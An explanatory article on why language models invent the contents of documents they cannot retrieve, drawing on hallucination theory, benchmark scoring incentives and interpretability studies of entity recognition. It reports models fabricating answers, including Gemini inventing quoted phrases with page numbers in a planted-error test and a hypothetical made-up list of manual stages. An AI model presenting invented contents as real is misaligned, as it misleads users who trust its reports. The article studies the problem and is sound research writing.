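# How language models invent the contents of documents they cannot retrieve

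## What happens when a model is asked about a document it does not have

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them about documents, such as what a report recommends or how a manual orders its steps. Sometimes the model has no copy of the document and describes its contents anyway. Describing a document's contents without having information about them is called fabrication, though the word does not imply an intent to deceive here.

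Take a hypothetical case. A user types, "What are the five stages in the Harbour Towns Flood Warden Manual?" The title is an invention, but a fluent model could still reply that the manual sets out these stages:

1. Preparation. Wardens map the properties at risk and note which residents would need help.
2. Monitoring. They watch tide tables, weather forecasts and official flood alerts.
3. Warning. They knock on doors and pass alerts to households and harbour businesses.
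4. Response. They help people move to safety and keep the emergency services informed.
5. Recovery. They record the damage, support the clean-up and review how the plan worked.

A model could produce every line of the answer from the wording of the question and a general idea of what flood wardens do, even though the answer reads like a summary of a real booklet.

### Where the five stages come from

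"Manual" is the category label, the word in the title that names the kind of document. Manuals give ordered instructions to people with a job to do, so the answer has numbered steps for the wardens to carry out. If the title had ended in "Annual Report", the model would probably have invented a foreword and a page of accounts. The more specific details come from the subject words, with the tide tables and harbour businesses coming from "Harbour Towns" and the alerts and door-knocking from "Flood Warden".

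The overall shape, from preparation through to recovery, comes from the domain prior, which is what a model predicts about documents in a field before it has any information about a particular one. This prior works well for flood warden handbooks because real ones closely resemble each other. Kent Prepared's *Flood Warden Handbook*, written for volunteers in south-east England, divides the role into before, during and after a flood. Parwich Parish Council's handbook has the same three headings and an almost identically worded introduction, though it puts the safety chapter before the chapter on the warden's role rather than after it. A model trained on a few of these handbooks could outline another reasonably well without having processed it.

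A model's prior can suggest what a document covers in general, but not its particulars. Kent Prepared recommends that a warden take on no more than 25 properties at risk. It also recommends that wardens not live in a home vulnerable to flooding, since they cannot easily pass on warnings while protecting their own house. Nobody could work out either rule from the title, and users presumably open a manual to find rules like these. A fabricated answer will tend to omit them or give a different plausible number.

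Both real handbooks have three phases, but the question presupposes that the manual exists, that it has stages and that there are five of them. A model that accepts this has to stretch three phases into five, and it could have stretched them to seven if the user had asked for seven.

The wording of a question affects how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked six open models, all fairly small by current standards, about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They counted every reply that did not decline to answer as a hallucination. The rate was 16.2% when they asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant.

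*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Given 48 papers in batches of eight, the model found 4 of the 144 planted errors. It also reported two phrases that were in none of the papers, "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and supposed original wording, in exactly the table format the researchers had requested. This was a single run of one model, so 4 in 144 is weak evidence of a general rate. But it shows that an answer can match a request in style and layout while having almost nothing to do with the documents.

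### Memory, context and search

The contents of a document can reach a model's answer from three places. The first is parametric memory, the information stored in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The second is the context, the text and files present in the conversation. The third is search, where software outside the model fetches pages and adds them to the context.

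A language model's parametric memory is easy to mistake for an archive. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, explains that the model does not keep the texts it saw in training and cannot look up answers inside itself. This is slightly simplified, since models can reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word, but it is accurate enough for a manual that appeared on the web once or twice.

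The model writes the same way whichever of the three places holds the document, and also when none does. It produces text one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything so far (the question, any files and its own partial answer) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "The five stages are: 1." the word "Preparation" is a likely continuation. Once that word is in the text, "Monitoring" or "Warning" becomes likely for the next item, and "Recovery" for the last.

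If the manual were in the context, its real headings would normally get the highest probabilities. Without it, the model still computes a probability for every token, and the title and the domain prior determine which tokens are most likely.

*PatchLens* (2026), a work on explaining model internals to non-experts, includes a quiz question about a chatbot without search that cites a nonexistent court case. The correct answer is that the model predicted likely text, just as it does when it produces true statements. The wrong answers are probably common guesses, such as that the model fetched the wrong entry from a database of facts or had a temporary glitch.

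Models can and do answer "I have no information about that manual." Whether a model says this or invents a list of the manual's contents depends on its training, which on one theoretical account rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), the computation inside the model contains information that separates grounded answers from fabricated ones, but the standard interface passes on only the finished text, so the user has little basis for telling them apart.

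### Fabrication, hallucination and abstention

Hallucination is the wider term, covering any fluent model output that is false or unsupported. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it similarly and divides it into types. A model can contradict a known fact, such as by naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. It can invent something, such as a Sarah Collins who travelled to Mars in 2022. It can also depart from a text the user supplied.

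*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes outright inventions as information that does not exist in reality but is presented as true. For documents, it is more useful to define fabrication by what information the model had. If a real Harbour Towns manual turned up and covered preparation, warning and recovery, the hypothetical answer would be partly right. It would still be a fabrication, because the model had no information about that manual when it produced the list.

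Misreading a document is a different fault from inventing its contents. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) separate what is true from what the model can see of it, and two of their examples show the contrast. In one, the model has a complete news article about a company whose revenue fell short of expectations, but writes in its summary that revenue exceeded them. In the other, the model has no source text and says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Anyone can catch the misreading by checking the summary against the article. Invented manual contents are like the Nobel answer, because the conversation contains no source to check them against.

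A study's hallucination rate also depends on how it defines hallucination. Liu and colleagues treat an output as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false. In another of their examples, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. They mark its invented capital as false but its invented population as "unknown", because nothing confirms or refutes the figure. By that standard, some invented details about an untraceable manual would not count as hallucinations.

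The alternative is abstention, in which the model replies that it does not know, cannot find or has not received something. A model can also abstain too much. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) imagines a model facing a question about recent diplomatic negotiations. One reply invents a trade deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, and another disclaims knowledge even of things the model does know. A sensible middle course for the flood manual would be to say that it has no information about this manual, then help without making claims about it by adding that flood-warden handbooks generally divide the work into before, during and after a flood.

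Jung and Gonen define abstention loosely, including replies that ask for more context, suggest the user mistyped a name, or openly guess by breaking the name into parts. They also include replies that decline to give a detail but assume the thing exists. A model that answers "no publication date is available for the Harbour Towns manual" has abstained about the date but left the user believing that the manual exists. When they checked 64 abstentions by hand, about 17% contained false or invented claims about related matters.

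### Three ways for a document to be missing

The user who gets the five stages cannot tell from the reply why the model lacked the manual. Researchers test the three possible reasons in different ways.

The manual may exist but have left little trace in the training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's crawler, which collects web pages for training, follows site owners' instructions on what it may copy and does not access pages behind a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA. The models' knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so a manual published that July would be missing too. Even a page the crawler did collect may be too rare for the model to recall.

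The manual may not exist. The user may have misremembered the title, or another chatbot may have invented it. The model should then question the title, but from memory alone it will struggle to tell a non-existent manual from an obscure one, since it can recall nothing about either. Jung and Gonen found some support for this. They compared invented names with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and with common ones, which had at least 500. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare names (0.755) and only weakly with those on common names (0.322). Invented titles therefore look like a reasonable stand-in for obscure ones in testing whether a model abstains, but they can't be used to test how accurately it describes a real document.

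The manual may instead be an undelivered document, meaning a file, image or page that the user believes the model has but that never reached its context. In principle this is the easiest case to get right, because the model only has to report correctly what is in the conversation and needs no knowledge of flood manuals. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, describes a test in which Anthropic used 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that called for tools the model did not have.

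A model can improve in one of these situations and not in another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", which includes inventing the contents of a file it never received. But when asked factual questions without access to documents or search, it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

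### When the assistant can search

Search removes part of the problem. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helps commercial assistants abstain on invented names, probably because an empty results page is itself a strong hint. They doubt that it settles the matter, since a rare term may return a few matches and still draw a hallucinated answer, and some workplaces rule search out for privacy or safety. The companies' own help pages show several more gaps:

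- The search may never run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states only that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a prompt could benefit from current information, and a question about an old manual may not look like such a prompt. Where an administrator has switched search off, OpenAI notes, ChatGPT cannot search even if the user asks it to.
- It may run and miss the page. Some organisations use a version of ChatGPT that searches only OpenAI's stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* lists reasons for a page to be missing from that store, including sites that block crawlers, login requirements and pages that few people visit. A parish council's flood manual could easily fall into the last group.
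- It may find the page and fail to open it, as with a paywall. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation for developers, shows that the model then receives an error code in place of the text. Developers can also cap the length of what comes back, and the tool cuts off the rest. A long manual might arrive with its contents page and without its chapters, in which case the chapter titles in an answer would be real and the detail under them guesswork.
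- An upload may only half work. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, a user can successfully attach a recording that the chosen model cannot transcribe. Images inside files saved to a project may not reach the model either, so it could have the manual's text and lack the diagram that shows the stages.

An error code appears in the model's context, so the model can report the failure. A failure that leaves no sign is worse. Parekh and colleagues gave Gemini every paper as a web address. Gemini did not report a problem, and the researchers cannot tell whether it had too much text to handle or never received some of it.

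Theory, studies of model internals and training experiments can help explain why a model produces the list of stages instead of abstaining. Controlled tests measure how often it does so under conditions the researchers chose. Reports from everyday use show that people encounter fabrication without looking for it, but such reports cannot establish how often this happens. Tests of remedies can show that a change lowers the rate without explaining why.

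## Theoretical arguments for why models guess

Probability theory helps explain why a model with no record of the Harbour Towns manual is likely to generate plausible contents for it. The way developers test models may be one reason later training does not fully correct this.

### Averaging over possible documents

Suppose the title could name any of many documents, and call each candidate d. By the ordinary rules of probability:

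P(contents | title) = Σ P(d | title) × P(contents | d)

The left-hand side is the probability of particular contents, given the title. P(d | title) is the probability that the title names document d, and P(contents | d) is the probability that d has those contents. The Σ means adding up the product of these two probabilities for every candidate document.

If a model can recall the manual, nearly all the weight falls on that document and the sum reduces to its contents. If it can't, the title still narrows the possibilities, but the weight spreads over every flood warden manual that might exist. The sum is then an average for the category, which is the domain prior. A chapter on flood warnings gets a high probability because most such manuals have one, while any specific limit on properties per warden, such as 25, gets a low probability because manuals can differ on it. Training pushes a model's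 predictions towards the result of this sum, although no model carries it out explicitly.

The average is a reasonable forecast. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a weather forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day. This forecaster is calibrated, meaning that it rains on the stated share of days, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Relying on the average becomes a problem when a model generates text, because it must then commit to one set of contents.

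Suppose, for illustration, that six chapter topics are typical of flood warden manuals, and each has a 70% chance of being in the real one. A model that lists all six will get 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 right on average. If the topics are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Each topic is likely to be right, yet the list contains at least one invented chapter 88% of the time. Real topics tend to occur together, which would raise the 12%, though never above 70%. A user who checks two of the chapters will find both in the manual about half the time, and may well then trust the other four.

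In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007, respectively. All three titles would suit a researcher in this field, and none of the chatbots had searched the web.

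The average also explains why "I don't know" is an unlikely continuation. People who write about what a manual contains usually have the manual, so they seldom admit ignorance. Kalai and Vempala make this point about training data in general, using the invented prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true completion. The question about the five stages may also have no true answer if the Harbour Towns manual does not exist.

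### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model must generate falsehoods even if its training data contains none. In their simplified setting, a model learns from n documents, each drawn independently from the same fixed source. Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information such as who ate what for lunch and where. The model generates text without a prompt.

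The proof needs two more assumptions. There must be at least e^s false factoids for every true one, where a larger s means that truths are rarer. And once training is over, the data must give no reason to favour any unseen factoid over another, either as more likely to be true or as likely to come up more often. Then, for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis_b(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

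- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model, g, generates a factoid from H, the set of false ones.
- MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.
- Mis_b(g, p) is miscalibration. To compute it, sort the factoids into b bins by the probability the model gives them, and replace each factoid's true frequency, p, with the average for its bin. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities, and is zero for a calibrated model.
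- δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, with a million documents, a billion falsehoods for every fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms total about 0.6 percentage points. If 20% of the training data consists of facts seen once and miscalibration is 5%, the model must hallucinate at least 14.4% of the time.

Facts seen once matter because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next draw will be new. If a fifth of the training facts appear once, about a fifth of the facts in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model must therefore give at least roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and since the false ones vastly outnumber the true, nearly all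 of that probability goes to falsehoods.

It is less obvious how the theorem applies to documents. Kalai and Vempala expect books and articles to be mentioned repeatedly, on CVs, institutional web pages and indexes, so they see no statistical need for a model to invent references. But they suggest that public meeting notes may hold details that appear nowhere else. Several web pages might list the title of a parish flood manual, while only the manual itself gives its property limit. If so, the theorem applies more to the manual's contents than to its title.

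Some of the contents are not arbitrary either. Kalai and Vempala point out that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns such habits might hallucinate less. The before, during and after phases of flood warden handbooks are a similar pattern. A looser version of the theorem allows for patterns by letting the most likely unseen factoid be up to r times as likely as the average one. The third term becomes 3re^(−s)/δ, so the guarantee weakens as the patterns get stronger. *Innovation* (2026) shows that another version, which drops the assumption that unseen factoids have equal expected frequencies, becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The theory therefore applies much better to the property limit than to the chapter headings.

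Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship first on a simple model that picks each item using only the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

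They also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on synthetic biographies. In one, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% but made the model less calibrated, a trade-off the formula allows. The same repetition increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", so the people who proved the theorem apparently reviewed this test of it.

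*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes the theorem to mean that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates, provided the model is calibrated enough. Miao and Kearns are more cautious. They considered treating the bound as an equation, but found that the coefficients varied widely with model type, model size and data. Their experiments support the direction of the effect but don't provide a figure that can be applied to a commercial assistant.

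### From judging answers to generating them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues replaces this argument with a more general one. It starts from a different task, judging whether a finished text is valid. E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, V is the set of those that don't, and |E| and |V| are their sizes. "I don't know" counts as valid. Half the items in the judging test come from error-free training text, and half are drawn at random from E.

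Any language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise "error". For any base model, meaning one that has gone through only the initial training on text prediction, and any training distribution without errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges in the "Is-It-Valid" test. The letter δ now denotes a form of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own texts fall above the 1/|E| cutoff and how often real texts do.

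The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. The first is accepting an erroneous text as valid, which happens only if the model gives it a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each one accepted adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is rejecting a valid text because its probability falls below the cutoff. A calibrated model generates texts from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in real writing. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since none has a probability above 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors.

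For a property limit in a manual that the model has never processed, a judge would have no basis for choosing between "no more than 25" and "no more than 30". This makes err_iiv high, so the formula gives a high rate of generated errors. Spelling follows learnable patterns, so a model that invents a limit will still spell "properties" correctly.

Kalai and Vempala had left out both prompts and abstention, and the new analysis includes them. With prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. The paper then returns to arbitrary facts. Each prompt c has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others, and each training example gives either that answer or "I don't know". With N training examples and probability at least 99%:

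err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The bound is fairly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about sr in this setting.

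"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises its result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full formula gives a lower minimum. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, it is 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. For questions with few plausible answers, the formula can fail to set any minimum. If every question asked how many stages a manual has, and each had five plausible wrong numbers, the term that depends on the number of wrong answers would alone subtract 40 percentage points.

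Adding many "I don't know" examples to the training text would not necessarily fix the problem. The theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated base model abstains on a kind of question as often as its training text does, and that frequency need not be related to what the model can recall.

This theory does not easily explain invented references, because published works should have a low singleton rate, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model could therefore get a flood manual wrong even if the manual had appeared on several websites.

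### How grading rewards a guess

After initial training, developers put a model through post-training, which turns it into an assistant and usually also aims to reduce hallucination. Models still guess after this stage. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

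One explanation for why models guess is that the benchmarks usually used to compare them reward it. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is still true for models that can search, whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The proof assumes that some reply other than an abstention earns the point. This is always true when the question asks for a person's birthday, because one date is correct. When the question asks for the stages described in a manual that does not exist, every list is wrong, and only a reply that rejects the question could earn the point. A benchmark made up of such questions need not reward fabrication, even if it grades replies only as right or wrong.

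To remove the incentive, the 2025 paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is c, the expected score of answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint has 2, a misprint), and a guess with a 20% chance of being right no longer pays:

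| | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold rule, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score of a 20% guess | 0.2 | 0.2 − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2 |

Whether a model should guess a list of contents depends heavily on what counts as one answer. Suppose again that each of the six chapters has a 70% chance of being right, and that t is 0.5, so an error loses 1 point. If the grader marks each chapter separately, the list has an expected score of +2.4. If a single wrong chapter makes the whole list wrong, the expected score is about −0.76 and the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would suit open-ended answers better.

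OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, illustrates the incentive to guess with two of the company's models, both since replaced by newer ones. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a 3-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would average −2.01 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, although nobody had told it that errors would be penalized.

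A rerun for the 2026 paper shows how much this caution depends on instructions. Under the ordinary prompt, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, abstentions fell to 1.5%. Accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, and errors rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional guesses seem to have been right, so abstaining had mostly prevented errors.

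The same paper tested a safeguard on four stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but all four models scored higher with it when each error carried a 1-point penalty.

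### How far the arguments reach

None of the bounds rules out a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe one that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the model is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can also make real models less well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam match its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Small models can abstain too. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence.

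The bounds also do not predict how often a particular assistant will invent the contents of a manual. Estimating that would require the singleton rate for facts of this kind in its training data and a measure of its calibration after post-training, and even then the result would be only a minimum. Measuring the effect of rarity directly requires tests on real but little-known documents.

The incentive argument assumes that companies develop models to score well on benchmarks, and the evidence for this is thinner. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide could still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They also note that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on several of these tests. This shows how the benchmarks work and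 that companies care about them, but not that the scores shape training. The 2026 paper asserts that developers effectively optimise for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but cites nothing in support. OpenAI's post concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may have seen this happen there, but they present no such evidence.

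*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If reward models favour confident, fluent answers, they could encourage guessing even without a public leaderboard. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining and found that changing the reward changed the balance between accuracy and hallucination. This is good evidence that training rewards can affect guessing, but it does not show whether public benchmarks determine those rewards in practice.

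At least one critic, russabbott, rejects OpenAI's account, responding "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*. OpenAI's own example also complicates the account. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored below its predecessor on accuracy, so pressure to score well on this benchmark did not prevent the release of a model that guesses much less.

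## Evidence from inside the model: recognising a name without recalling the facts

The theoretical arguments do not explain how a model computes its probabilities. Interpretability researchers study this by recording the numbers inside a model as it processes a question, then changing some of them to test whether the answer changes. Their experiments suggest that a model can favour the right kind of answer without retrieving anything about the subject, and that its tendency to abstain depends partly on whether the subject's name is familiar. A familiar name can therefore keep a model from abstaining even when it cannot recall the fact the user wants.

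### How a model recalls a fact

A model given the words "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each completed about 1,200 such prompts. They used only prompts that the models completed correctly.

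Both models represent each token as a list of numbers, which they revise layer by layer. Every layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which updates each token separately. Recall usually took three steps:

1. The model assembles the subject. Early MLPs add information to the last token of the name, the only one that can draw on the whole name. When the researchers converted the numbers at that token into words, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%.
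2. The relation reaches the end of the prompt. Attention heads carry information from words such as "is owned by" to the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the model's answer by 35% to 45%.
3. The model extracts the attribute. Attention heads in later layers pick out the attribute that fits the relation and copy it from the name to the last token. Blocking the path from the name lowered the probability by up to 60%.

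Before extraction, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the name's last token pointed to, and the attention heads moved it to first place. But the researchers observed extraction in only 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, so the three steps do not account for every correct answer. The location of the steps also varies by model. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-based models, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

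If nothing from or about the Harbour Towns manual was in the training data, the early MLPs can add only general associations with words such as "flood" and "warden", so the attention heads have no property limit to extract.

### What remains when the subject contributes nothing

A model can still produce an answer without that extraction, because the wording of the question promotes answers too. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined a small, handwritten set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They found that several parts of the model raise the scores of possible next words independently, and that these contributions add up:

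- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do so even when the connection is irrelevant. "Michael Jordan is from the country of" still raised the score of "basketball".
- Relation heads read from "country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs at the last token promote an even wider range of countries, without favouring the correct one.

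"Italy" wins because it gets support from both the subject and the relation. A simplified version with invented scores shows what happens if the subject's contribution disappears:

| Next word | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Total without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the subject, the model still favours countries over other words but has no basis for choosing the right one. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads promote some capital cities more than others, and that these differences stay much the same whichever country is in the prompt. A model could therefore give the same few answers for many unfamiliar subjects.

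This is an inference from successful recall, because the researchers kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely words. Their preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Research at Anthropic gives a direct example of such a guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces the research for general readers. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model since superseded, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting. The model had no apparent information about anyone of that name. It continued with "Pickleball", which fits the sentence but has no connection with Batkin, and explained what pickleball is.

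Unlike the name "Michael Batkin", a title such as "Flood Warden Manual" contains words that could themselves lead a model to suitable contents. An invented list of contents should therefore sound more plausible than an invented sport, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A post-trained model can also decline to answer. To find out what influences this, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for internal signals that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024).

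The researchers took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model for details of each. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest. A lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group, but they needed only a reasonable separation between the groups.

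They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can identify. For each one, the researchers calculated a separation score:

separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

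A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown-name features. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for films could not rank first. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

The top unknown-name feature in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown. It also responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", where a small change to a famous name was enough to activate it. The researchers selected these examples, so they do not show how reliably the feature detects a nearly correct title. In a more systematic check on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-name features were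 active more often and known-name features less often.

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time. Removing that feature's influence from the model's weights made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of abstaining. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

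The interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's existing activity at that point. The researchers compared them with equally strong changes to randomly chosen features, which makes it less likely that any large disturbance would have had the same effect. They had found the features in the base model, so chat training appears to have used a signal that already existed.

In the experiments, strengthening the unknown-name feature also weakened the link between the name and the attention heads that extract attributes, even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to abstain and also make it harder for the model to retrieve whatever information it has.

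A model's report of whether it recognises a name is a poor guide to this signal. When researchers asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted this answer only modestly. If a model invents a summary of a manual and the user then asks whether it is sure it knows the manual, it may wrongly say yes.

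### Abstention as the default

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated part of the model's computation with features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

When asked in chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer. The trace showed that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. A name also activates "unknown name" features by default, and these too favour declining. Other features promoted the names of sports, as expected from the word "sport" in the question, but the features favouring abstention had a stronger effect.

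When the question named Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Recognising the name both helped to supply the answer and switched off the default that would have prevented one.

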